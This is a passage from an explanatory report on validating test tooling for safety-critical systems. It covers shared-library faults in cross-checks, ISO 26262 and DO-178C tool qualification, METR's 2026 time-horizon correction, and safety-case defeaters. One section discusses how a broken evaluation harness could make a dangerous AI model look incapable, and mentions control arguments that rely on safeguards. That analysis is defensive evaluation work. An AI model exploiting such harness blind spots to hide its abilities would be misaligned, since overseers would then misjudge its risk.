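| Simulator | Two test harnesses both run CARLA | A collision that CARLA doesn't register |
| Authors' assumptions | One team plans both sets of tests | No wheelchair users in either |

Before relying on a cross-check, the team should list the components of both tools and look for any they share. This would have drawn attention to auto_LiRPA, but it wouldn't reveal a difficulty that leads separate programmers to make the same mistake, such as forgetting the 180°.

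### Tools that work differently

If two tools of the same kind tend to miss the same failures, a tool of a different kind may do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulties, so a failure x now has two miss probabilities, a(x) and b(x). The probability that both tools miss a random failure is

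(average of a(x)) × (average of b(x)) + covariance of a(x) and b(x).

The covariance is positive if both tools tend to miss the same failures. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. This happens when the failures that one tool has trouble finding tend to be easy for the other, and the pair is then less likely to miss a failure than two independent tools would be.

For example, suppose half of the detector's failures depend on how a pedestrian looks at dusk and half on split-second timing. The simulator misses 19% of the dusk failures, because it draws people too sharply, but only 1% of the timing failures. Test-track trials miss 1% of the dusk failures and 19% of the timing failures, because drivers can't repeat a manoeuvre exactly. Each method misses 10% of failures on average, but both miss only 0.19 × 0.01, or 0.19%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent across all failures.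 Two simulators that each missed 19% of the dusk failures and 1% of the timing failures would both miss 1.81%.

These numbers are invented to show the effect, and real tools may not complement each other this well. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, concede that negative covariance is probably rare between versions of a program. They find it more plausible between fault-finding methods, such as testing and code analysis, which often target different kinds of fault. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, even if the covariance isn't negative, using two tools of the same kind is the worst case.

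Littlewood and colleagues also show that repeating one method brings diminishing returns. A fault that the first round missed is probably hard for that method to find, so a second round is likely to miss it too. This gives the carmaker another reason to add track trials rather than more simulations.

### When a second pass lowers confidence

Simulations and track trials can serve as two legs of one safety argument. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright examined a simple two-legged argument, with one leg based on testing and the other on verification. In a fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt about the claim to a third. But they found other cases in which adding a second leg that fully supported the claim lowered confidence in it. They took no position on whether this happens with real experts and real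 systems.

The 100,000 imaginary projects from earlier show how this is possible. One in five has an unsafe system, 1% have a simulator that passes everything, and 0.27% of the systems that pass are unsafe.

Now every project adds a second simulator. When it works, it rejects almost all unsafe systems, but also half of the safe ones. But both simulators use the same collision library, which contains the fault that makes the first one pass everything. So in the same 1% of projects, the second simulator also passes everything.

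In the 99,000 projects without the fault, 39,600 safe systems pass both simulators and practically no unsafe ones do. In the 1,000 projects with the fault, all 800 safe and 200 unsafe systems pass. So 200 of the 40,600 systems that pass both simulators are unsafe, or 0.49%. Passing the strict simulator is evidence of the fault, because safe systems often fail that simulator when it works, while every system passes when the library is faulty. The second pass therefore nearly doubles the probability that the system is unsafe.

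If the second simulator instead had its own library, with a separate 1% chance of such a fault, and the two simulators missed unsafe systems independently, only about 2 of the 40,400 systems that passed both would be unsafe. That is 0.006%, about one-eightieth of the figure with the shared library. The test reports would look the same in both cases. A project could tell the cases apart by sending a planted failure through both simulators, since a faulty shared library would make both pass it.

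## Qualifying the tool separately from the system under test

Planted failures and cross-checks show how one version of a simulator behaved. If an engineer later updates the collision library, the results may no longer apply. Safety standards deal with this through *tool qualification*, which means documented evidence that a tool is fit for one stated use in a safety-related project. This evidence concerns the tool, so the team gathers it separately from its evidence about the detector.

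According to *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013), programs that generate and run tests automatically need qualification because their algorithms are complex. An unnoticed failure in such a program could mask errors in the system under test.

### Harm, detection and evidence

The standards for cars, aircraft and industrial equipment use different terms but follow much the same reasoning. The team works out what harm a fault in the tool could do and how likely somebody is to notice it. The team has to produce more evidence when the potential harm is greater or the fault is more likely to go unnoticed.

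In *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, Bagnara (2021) distinguishes tools that can put defects into a product, such as a compiler, from tools that can fail to detect them, such as a program that checks code against a rulebook. He adds that the required evidence depends on what the tool replaces. A compiler needs less evidence if engineers check its output by hand, while a code checker needs more if the team drops some tests because the checker found nothing.

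The user of the tool is fully responsible for qualifying it, and the result holds only for a specific application (*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools*, 2021). The carmaker therefore can't qualify a simulator just by buying a "certified" one. Bagnara, chief technology officer of a company that makes code-checking software, dismisses talk of certified tools as a marketing hoax. The first edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, did recommend certified tools but gave little guidance on how to certify one, according to MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB.

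### How ISO 26262 classifies a tool

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, covers tools in clause 11 of part 8. The team lists each use of the tool and how the tool could malfunction in that use, then gives each possible malfunction two ratings.

*Tool impact* is TI1 if the team can argue that the malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor hide one. Otherwise it is TI2. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if the team is highly confident that something in its process will prevent or reveal the malfunction, TD2 if its confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. The two ratings determine the *tool confidence level*, or TCL, as set out in Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*:

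| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL1 requires no qualification, while TCL2 and TCL3 do. Bagnara and Siemens use the same table but interpret the name "tool confidence level" differently. Bagnara takes it to mean how much confidence in the tool must still be established, so TCL1 is low, while Siemens takes it to mean how much confidence the team already has, so TCL1 is high.

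Since a tool's errors can be detected anywhere in the process, the same tool can have different confidence levels in two projects. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German association of electrical and electronics manufacturers, gives the example of a program that generates C code. The generator is at TCL3 if nobody checks the code, but at TCL1 if engineers fully test and review it or a separate program checks it. ZVEI warns that a later change to the process, such as removing a redundant tool, can invalidate the rating.

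ISO 26262 offers four methods of qualification:

- *increased confidence from use*, based on a documented history of similar use;
- *evaluation of the development process* that produced the tool;
- *validation*, which means testing the tool against its requirements for the stated use;
- *development in accordance with a safety standard*.

The methods are the same for TCL2 and TCL3, but Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* notes that the preferred ones vary with the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). ASIL runs from A to D, with D for the most serious hazards. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, the standard recommends all four methods but gives more weight to validation and development to a safety standard.

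A history of use is particularly weak evidence that a grader is reliable, because users rarely notice when a test wrongly passes. Users could easily be satisfied for years with a simulator that does not account for children.

Validation must use the exact configuration that the project will use. Bagnara shows why with C, whose 1999 standard leaves 112 details to each compiler. If each detail has at least two options, there are at least 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, versions of the language. A code checker set up for the wrong version analyses a different program from the one the compiler builds. Settings such as the number of updates per second matter in the same way for the carmaker's simulator.

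Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020) describe a real qualification by validation in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*. They used NuSMV, an open-source program that searches the states a system can reach, on a BMW driving system with a backup channel. They wanted to verify that the car would switch correctly after any of 48 failures, or any two of them in either order (48 × 47 = 2,256 pairs).

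To qualify NuSMV, the team put deliberate faults into the model's states, its communication links and the table of failure combinations, and checked that the tool reported violations. They also restricted who could use the tool. An independent review confirmed that the work complied with ISO 26262. Verifying the system revealed one theoretical failure that, with very specific timing, activated two operating modes at once.

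### Classifying the carmaker's tools

Clause 11 covers tools for the activities that ISO 26262 requires, whereas a detector that misses people without malfunctioning comes under ISO 21448. The same classification is still useful for tools used in ISO 21448 work. Renesas, a chipmaker, says carmakers should evaluate AI tools, including simulators and model-training tools, under ISO 26262.

Every fault in the table below is TI2, because it could hide a dangerous failure. Without a later check, each one is also TD3 and therefore TCL3.

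| Fault | Later check | Level with the check |
|---|---|---|
| The contact calculation overlooks children | A separate program recalculates contact from recorded positions | TCL1 |
| The harness loads last month's detector | The team compares the loaded file's fingerprint with the release record | TCL1 |
| The final script counts crashed runs as clean | A separate program counts the runs that reached the pedestrian | TCL1 |
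| The grader takes its list of pedestrians from the detector | A separate program compares the list with the scenario file | TCL1 |
| Pedestrians look too sharp at dusk | The team drives a few dusk trials on a test track | TCL2 at best |

The fingerprint check resembles another of ZVEI's examples, in which a version-control tool that might fetch the wrong file is at TCL1 if the user verifies the file's checksum against an external database.

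The ratings for the last fault are a matter of judgement. A few trials would probably reveal a detector that missed everyone at dusk, but not one that missed one person in fifty. The other checks can't help, because the recorded positions are correct even when the images are not. According to Tudoor, a website that explains the procedure, only the combinations of use and error above TCL1 need qualification. The carmaker could therefore concentrate on the simulator's images.

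The scheme is weak where two tools check each other. ZVEI gives a code generator TCL1 if a second generator independently produces the same code and the team compares the results. Both are unlikely to fail in the same way, so neither is thought to need qualification. But α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed in the same way on the same 10 cases because they shared a library. The carmaker should at least qualify the program that recalculates contact, since it is short and several of the TCL1 ratings would depend on programs like it.

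A team also has an incentive to claim TD1, since that avoids the work of qualification. ISO 26262 doesn't define how much confidence counts as high. The carmaker could quantify its confidence by planting 60 collisions in the recorded positions. If the checking program reports all 60, the carmaker can be 95% confident that the program misses at most about 5% of similar collisions.

### Aircraft and industrial equipment

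For aircraft software, the standard DO-178C sets how strictly a tool must be qualified, and its companion DO-330 describes the qualification work. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) summarises DO-330 as requiring qualification when a tool's output alone doesn't show whether that output is correct, which is certainly the case for a simulated run that reports no failures.

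DO-178C has three criteria for classifying tools. Criterion 1 covers tools that could insert an error because their output becomes part of the aircraft's software. Criterion 2 covers tools that could miss an error and whose results justify reducing or dropping other checks or development steps. Criterion 3 covers tools that could miss an error but don't replace anything beyond the task they automate. There are five *tool qualification levels*, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The software level is A if a failure could be catastrophic and D if the effects would be minor.

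| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the user mainly has to show that the tool does what the project needs. TQL-4 also calls for the tool to have its own requirements and be tested against them.

Aviation rules don't bind the carmaker, but its numbers show why criterion 2 makes sense. With a 1% doubt about the tooling and 300 clean track trials, the bound on the total risk was 0.0002 per encounter. If the team cancels the trials because the simulations went well, r returns to 1 and the bound rises to 0.0101, about fifty times as high.

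The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, sorts tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the running program. T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss a defect but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce something that contributes to the program. T2 and T3 tools need documentation that defines their behaviour, but only T3 tools need evidence that they conform to it.

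The carmaker's grader is T2, and the program that trains the detector is T3. The simulator is T2 if the team uses it only for testing. If it also produces training images, as SMIRK's simulator did, it should count as T3, because an error such as pedestrians recorded half a metre too far left would end up in the network.

IEC 61508 and DO-178C are both more lenient towards tools that can only miss errors than towards tools that can introduce them. This is reasonable for ordinary software, because engineers also review the design and read the code, so they may still find a defect that the test tool missed. But they cannot tell from a neural network's weights that it fails to detect wheelchair users. Testing therefore provides most of the evidence, and a fault in the grader can do as much harm as a fault in the training program.

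### Rules for learned systems and simulations

The older standards were not written for learned systems. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) point out that IEC 61508 explicitly recommends against using artificial intelligence in safety-related systems, and that ISO 26262 doesn't cover the special properties of machine learning. They propose keeping ISO 26262 and extending its documents, including those on tool qualification.

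ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It includes a clause on confidence in the frameworks and tools that developers use to build AI models. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary standard that requires less agreement to publish than a full one.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in April 2020 and in its third edition since 2023, requires a developer's safety case to address tool qualification. But as Radlak and colleagues note, the standard sets no pass mark, so it doesn't specify how many planted faults a carmaker's simulator must catch.

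In aviation, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. Until regulators accept it, DO-330 remains the natural starting point for qualifying an aircraft maker's tools.

Regulators of automated driving have gone further on simulation. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use simulated tests as evidence if they show that the simulation is credible. The assessment covers five properties:

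- what the simulation can do and what risks come with using it;
- how closely its results match real measurements;
- whether its data and algorithms are sound;
- what training and experience its users need;
- whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

The manufacturer must also keep every version of the simulation software that produced data for the approval. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving contain a similar assessment.

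A *credibility assessment* like this fills a gap in ordinary tool qualification. A simulator could meet all its written requirements and still draw pedestrians too sharply at dusk, because nobody wrote a requirement about outlines. Comparing its images with real camera images from the same street could reveal the difference. Comparing the detector's results on both sets would be even better, because people can notice differences that don't affect a network and miss ones that do.

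*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) goes further, proposing that the standard's clauses on tool qualification and change management refer to the particular datasets, simulators and models of human observers that a team used to calibrate its safety measures. An assessor could then trace a safety figure back to the data and software that produced it. The carmaker could adopt this practice without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

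### Keeping the tool and the detector apart

These rules leave the carmaker some choice in how to organise the work. One workable arrangement is to treat the tooling as a separate product, with its own owner, requirements, tests and list of known defects. One requirement might be that the simulator reports every contact between the car and a pedestrian at least 80 cm tall. Because the requirement specifies a height, someone is likely to write a test with a child pedestrian.

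The team then qualifies one version of the tooling and freezes it before the 30,000 encounters begin. The freeze has to cover the settings, libraries and graphics drivers as well as the simulator's own code. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar practice at METR, where staff choose and adjust the software around a model on a small set of development tasks, then measure the model's time horizon on a separate, larger set.

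If a serious bug appears at run 12,000, the team should stop, repair it, repeat the affected parts of the qualification and restart the count. Continuing from run 12,001 would mix results from two different tools in the final count.

Freezing the tools also prevents a gradual loss of strictness. Suppose engineers make 20 seemingly minor repairs during a campaign, each to silence a false alarm, and each repair makes the tool miss 2% of the failures it would otherwise have reported. The detection rate falls to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and the bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 6,700.

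The people who check the tool should have no stake in whether the detector passes. If their bonus or manager's deadline depends on the release, they have a reason to investigate every reported failure but not the runs that report none. Bagnara's outline of the ISO 26262 procedure ends with a review by an independent party, and that reviewer should be able to block the use of the tool.

The team should also decide in advance what to repeat after a change, because people under time pressure tend to conclude that very little needs repeating.

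| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new version of the detector | 30,000 fresh encounters, plus planted faults that resemble the new version's likely failures |
| A camera with a different resolution | The comparison with real images and the tests of the connection to the detector, then the encounters |
| New code for detecting contact | The planted collisions, then the encounters |
| A new counting script | Tests of the script on records with known totals, then a recount of the stored results |
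| New kinds of road in the car's intended use | The classification of every tool, then any further qualification it requires |

A new detector requires engineers to measure the validation tool's detection rate again, because a rate measured with one detector may not hold for another. They should use new encounters, because the new detector may have been trained to handle the old ones.

The team will find some defects only after the campaign. Suppose an engineer then discovers that the contact calculation overlooked children, who appeared in 3,000 of the 30,000 encounters. The other 27,000 clean runs still support a bound of 1 in 9,000, but only for encounters without children. For encounters with children, the team has no bound until it recalculates the contacts from the recorded positions. If the team kept only the pass marks, it has to run those 3,000 encounters again.

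The review should include every decision that relied on the faulty verdicts. If the team chose between two detectors with this simulator, it may have picked the one that misses more children. The discovery should also raise q, the doubt about the tooling, since a simulator with one serious fault is more likely to have others.

### METR's correction of March 2026

A correction to METR's time horizons shows how such a review can work. METR records how often a model succeeds at each of about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which we can write as

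chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting method used *regularization*, an extra term that penalised large values of β. This made every curve slightly too shallow. Suppose a strong model succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks, and there are few longer tasks to show where its success rate falls to 50%. The estimated horizon is then 8 hours if β is 2, but 16 hours if β is 1.

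The actual effect was much smaller than in this example. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's new horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. For weak models, the penalty had tended to make the horizon too short, because a shallower curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length when most of the tasks are too hard for the model.

METR describes the cause as a "modelling mistake", and its *Progress Report* (2026) says the fix corrected a modelling error. Neither document mentions a coding error, and METR doesn't explain how the penalty got into the analysis. On the available evidence, the program correctly fitted a misspecified model. Regularization is a standard technique, but METR concluded that it had no good reason to push β towards zero.

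The distinction affects which checks could have caught the mistake. Comparing the program with its specification would not have revealed it if the specification included the penalty. METR might have caught it with a known-answer test, by generating artificial results for an imaginary model with a horizon of exactly 12 hours and checking whether the fit returned 12.

The mistake was in the last step of the analysis, so the recorded successes and failures were still valid, and METR could refit the curves without rerunning any models. It published a comparison of the old and new values for every model, and its analysis code and raw data are public, so others can repeat the calculation. METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart on 20 February, so the uncorrected values for those two models had been public for less than two weeks.

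METR also took the mistake as a reason to look for others. It found that several defensible choices would change the results more than the correction had. Other reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Most of the uncertainty therefore remained after METR corrected the penalty.

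METR could have labelled the March correction more clearly. When it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it gave the results a new version number, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes. It included the March correction in the list of updates but still calls the results Time Horizon 1.1, so two people can quote different values for the same model under the same version number. Anyone who had copied an old value into a forecast or a safety argument had to notice the correction and redo the work.

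### Paperwork, pace and cost

Critics often say that qualification documents a process and doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, and they are largely right. Schmid and colleagues showed that NuSMV detected the faults they planted, but didn't estimate what it might miss. ISO 26262 doesn't convert "qualified for TCL3" into a value of q, and the carmaker shouldn't invent one.

A team can include a measurement in its qualification, because validation is one of the four permitted methods. Testing the tool on 60 planted failures gives a detection rate with a confidence bound. That rate applies to later runs only if the team has records showing that nobody has changed the tool since the measurement.

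Qualification tests can be too narrow. Vendors often supply a *qualification kit*, a package of documents and of tests to run in the user's own set-up. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* presents generated tests that could serve as such a kit. They check the arithmetic of each building block more precisely than other kits do, but cover only a limited range of features. A kit for neural network verifiers that tested average pooling only with adjacent, non-overlapping windows would have missed the fault in α,β-CROWN. The user has to compare the features the kit covers with those the project uses.

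Another objection is that open-source tools change too quickly. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), software for automated vehicles often relies heavily on open-source tools and libraries whose developers didn't follow ISO 26262. Such tools can't be qualified by showing that they were developed to a safety standard, and a history of use is hard to build up if a new version appears every month. The carmaker must therefore rely mainly on validation.

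Validation can keep up with new releases if it runs automatically. Suppose the carmaker plants 300 failures in every new release of its simulator. At 13 minutes each, the time Foster and colleagues needed for a CARLA drive, this takes 65 hours of computing, compared with 6,500 hours for the full 30,000 encounters. The team can also stay with one version for the whole campaign, but it then has to accept that version's known bugs and document its workarounds.

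If a small program can check the output of a large one, developers can change the large one without requalifying it. This works for a verifier that writes certificates and for the contact calculation, but not for the simulator's images, which need a new comparison with real images whenever the graphics code changes.

Independence is expensive and may be the hardest part for a small company. Bagnara estimates that a good qualification kit reduces qualification effort by a factor of ten to a hundred. He works for a toolmaker, and his estimate concerns tools for C, where a published standard describes what the language's constructs should do. He puts the number of tests in a kit at thousands for a code checker and tens of thousands for a compiler. No comparable document describes how a pedestrian should look to a camera at dusk, so anyone building a simulator kit would first have to collect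 that information.

The checkers also need expertise, and the people who know a simulator's weaknesses best are usually its developers. Excluding them would make the review more independent but less likely to find problems. A company could instead ask the developers to propose faults to plant, and have an engineer from another project add others, choose which ones to run and count how many go undetected. The developers wouldn't know in advance which faults were in the set, and the engineer wouldn't need to understand all of the simulator's code.

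## Writing the doubt about tools into the safety case

The carmaker now has clean simulations, planted failures, track trials and qualification records. To get the car approved, it has to explain in a safety case what these show together. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the detector rarely fails dangerously in its intended use". An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence supports the smallest. Engineers usually draw this structure as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

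Doubt about tools enters near the bottom of the safety argument. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes a *measured claim*, which states what was observed, from a *useful claim*, which states what the observation means for the system. The carmaker's measured claim is that the tooling reported no dangerous failure in 30,000 encounters, and its useful claim is that no dangerous failure occurred. If the simulator overlooks children, the useful claim may be false even though the measured claim is true.

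### A step that often goes unstated

Many safety arguments go straight from the measured claim to the useful one. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) describes how test results can support the claim that a learned component is safe enough. He treats the results as "known facts" and leaves faults in the hardware and software that run the model to standards such as ISO 26262. This makes sense in a paper about the weaknesses of trained models, but a safety case that copies the structure doesn't account for the possibility that the simulator is wrong.

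AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, comes closer. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template argument that the team fills in for its own system. AMLAS is mainly for components such as image classifiers, not language models.

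The verification template requires the people who verify the model to work independently of its developers. The table compares the template's other main claims with faults from earlier sections.

| Claim in the template | Fault it could bring to light |
|---|---|
| The test data are sufficient for the requirement | No wheelchair users in the encounters |
| The test platform is representative of the real one | Pedestrians drawn too sharply at dusk |
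| The formal model is representative of the network and its environment | A proof that ignores rounding |
| The test results show that the requirement holds | None, because this is the step in doubt |
| The formal verification results prove the stated properties | None, for the same reason |

A careful team might check the contact calculation as part of the test platform. But the template has no separate claim that the grader, the counting script or the verifier works correctly, so a team could complete the template without examining those tools. The remedy is to add that claim and support it with evidence.

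### Claims about the tool

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give an example of such a claim in *Assurance 2.0*, a framework for building and challenging safety cases. In it, a test process is sound if the test oracle and procedure are sound and the tested software is the actual software. This inference also depends on a *side-claim* that nothing else threatens the result.

That side-claim is the hardest to support. The carmaker would have to search for everything that can go wrong in a test campaign, much as it searches for hazards in the car. It would find at least two more threats: the simulator may calculate a run incorrectly, and the final script may count crashed runs as clean. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend working out such a theory of sound testing separately, so that experts can review it once and other safety cases can reuse it.

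Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, put claims like these in a separate *confidence argument*. The safety argument gives the reasons the car is safe, and the confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. They think mixing the two makes both harder to follow. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* describes how to connect them with *assurance claim points*, which mark where the safety argument needs a confidence argument. The carmaker would put one on the link between "the tooling reported no failure" and "no failure occurred". The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends a separate confidence argument, according to *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments*.

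One drawback of the separation is that a busy reader may read only the safety argument. A 1% doubt about the tooling can weaken the carmaker's bound a hundredfold, so the team should at least state the main claim about the tooling next to the claim about the detector.

The evidence for a tool claim must also be able to distinguish a good tool from a bad one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an oracle that performed well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, this record shows nothing about how the oracle handles the new ones. One measure of the weight of evidence *e* for a claim *c* is

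(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is near 0 for useless evidence and 1 for the strongest.

Suppose the carmaker's evidence is that users have run the simulator for two years without complaint. A sound simulator might have a 95% chance of such a record, and one that overlooks children might have a 90% chance, because users rarely notice a false pass. The weight is then 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03. If the evidence is instead that the simulator reported all 60 planted collisions with children, the weight is 1, because a simulator that overlooks children could not have done so. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high" to exact probabilities, and rough ratings would be enough to distinguish these two pieces of evidence.

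### Doubts that somebody has to answer

A *defeater* is a recorded reason why part of a safety argument may be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes three kinds, which the carmaker example illustrates. A recording in which the car drives through a child contradicts the claim itself. Incomplete logs cast doubt on the quality of the evidence. If the harness loaded last month's detector, the evidence may be accurate but doesn't support the claim about the new detector.

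Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how to handle them:

1. Anyone with a doubt attaches it to a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Every claim that depends on that part, including the top claim, then counts as unsupported.
2. The team investigates and records the result as a small argument of its own.
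3. If the doubt turns out to be unfounded, the team marks it as refuted and keeps the record for later reviewers.
4. If the doubt is justified, the team changes the argument or the system. It may instead accept the doubt as a residual risk, but only if the risk is small enough.

Suppose an engineer suspects that the contact calculation overlooks small bodies. The team plants 60 collisions with children, and the tooling reports only 41. The engineer was right, so the team repairs the calculation and plants 60 new collisions, all of which the tooling reports. A colleague then points out that every planted child was standing, so the test did not cover children who had fallen over. This objection is a defeater of the refutation, and it reopens the original doubt until the team has planted collisions with children lying on the road.

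The procedure works only if somebody looks for defeaters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with safety cases written after the fact or treated as paperwork. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends giving the job to people whose goal is to find flaws, first within the team, then elsewhere in the organisation and finally outside it. It cites an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

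Accepted doubts can also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of proof obligations that an analysis tool can't settle and people have to review by hand. Ten of these might be acceptable, but not a hundred. The same applies to the carmaker's list of known simulator bugs, so the team should set a limit on the whole list as well as judging each bug.

### When a low score is the good news

The carmaker hopes that its tests will find no failures, but a company arguing that its AI model can't help anyone break into computers hopes that the model will fail the tests. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to a published template for this kind of *inability argument*. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The two supporting claims are that the model would not make conventional attacks more effective, even without safeguards,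 and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

The paper rates eight possible defeaters, several of which concern the evaluation. Evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks, combined scores may hide real abilities, and attackers may have data the evaluators lacked. The paper also warns that confirmation bias could lead developers to choose tasks less likely to bring out the dangerous ability. None of the eight is a bug in the harness or grader, although such a bug could make a dangerous model look harmless.

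Suppose a company gives its model 200 break-in tasks and will release it if the true success rate is below 5%. The model solves none of them, so by the 3/n rule its success rate is at most 1.5%. But the harness shows the model only the first 1,000 characters of each command's output, and the information it needs to continue usually comes after that. Nothing crashes, and in the transcripts the model seems to give up.

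The company tests its harness with 60 planted successes, which are scripts that each carry out a known solution, and the grader accepts all 60. This suggests that the tooling misses at most 5% of such successes, which raises the bound only to 1.6%. But the scripts don't read the output, so the missing text doesn't affect them, and they test the grader without showing whether a model can work through the harness.

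Two other checks would expose the bug. An engineer who tried a few tasks through the model's own interface would soon notice the missing text. The company could also run an older model with a known score. If that model had solved 30 of the 200 tasks in a working harness and now solved none, bad luck could not plausibly explain the drop, because the chance of 200 failures at a 15% success rate is about 1 in 100 trillion.

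The safety case should therefore include the claim that a model with the dangerous ability would have succeeded in this harness. The evidence would be the 60 scripts, the older model's score, the engineer's attempts and a review of failed transcripts. One doubt would remain, that better instructions or further training might bring out abilities the test missed. The company should withdraw the claim if anyone shows the model completing such a break-in.

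The safety case also needs a backup claim that doesn't depend on the harness. The paper describes *control arguments*, in which the company assumes that a model has a dangerous ability and argues that safeguards stop it from causing harm. If the company had good evidence for such an argument, a broken harness would not by itself make the release unsafe, as it could if the company relied only on an inability argument.

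### The dispute over numbers

The same paper shows how demanding a numerical target can be, using a fragment of the cyber argument with seven parts that must all hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, the developers would need 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. A 5% doubt about the harness alone would use up all the doubt that target allows.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give practitioners trustworthy results. Proponents usually present an example with a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past projects.

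Graydon and Holloway also changed the inputs in the proponents' examples and often got absurd results. One method combined confidence that the team had eliminated each hazard with confidence that the team's list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

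Practitioners also seem sceptical of quantitative methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

Bloomfield and Rushby defend a limited use of numbers. They calculate confidence only after the argument has passed a logical check and the team has dealt with the defeaters, so they would have rejected the argument in the hazard example before calculating anything. They also multiply by the confidence in the side-claim, which would lower the result in that example to 0.009%. In an earlier paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), probability is only one of four ways to assess a case, alongside logical soundness, the search for defeaters and the remaining risks.

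Bloomfield and Rushby point out that both words and numbers can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Managers of the space shuttle Challenger relied on risk figures that were far too optimistic, although engineers had serious concerns.

Their defence answers the hazard example, but choosing the right formula is still difficult. For three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, their formulas give anything from 55% to 99.7% confidence in the claim they support. The 55% figure is a worst case in which all three claims must hold. The 99.7% figure applies if each claim supports the conclusion in a different way and the doubts about them are independent. Choosing between them therefore requires a judgement about common-cause failures, which matters more here than the exact percentages.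 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the rules behind the 99.3% figure for general use, because they always give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument.

A worked example in the same report concerns an argument that relies on a test oracle nobody has examined. In the model, an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing the tests. If the team first requires a specification that is easy to test, which should lead to a better oracle, the chance falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they made up the inputs, so neither figure describes a real project. The calculation is still useful for finding the weak point, which here is the oracle.

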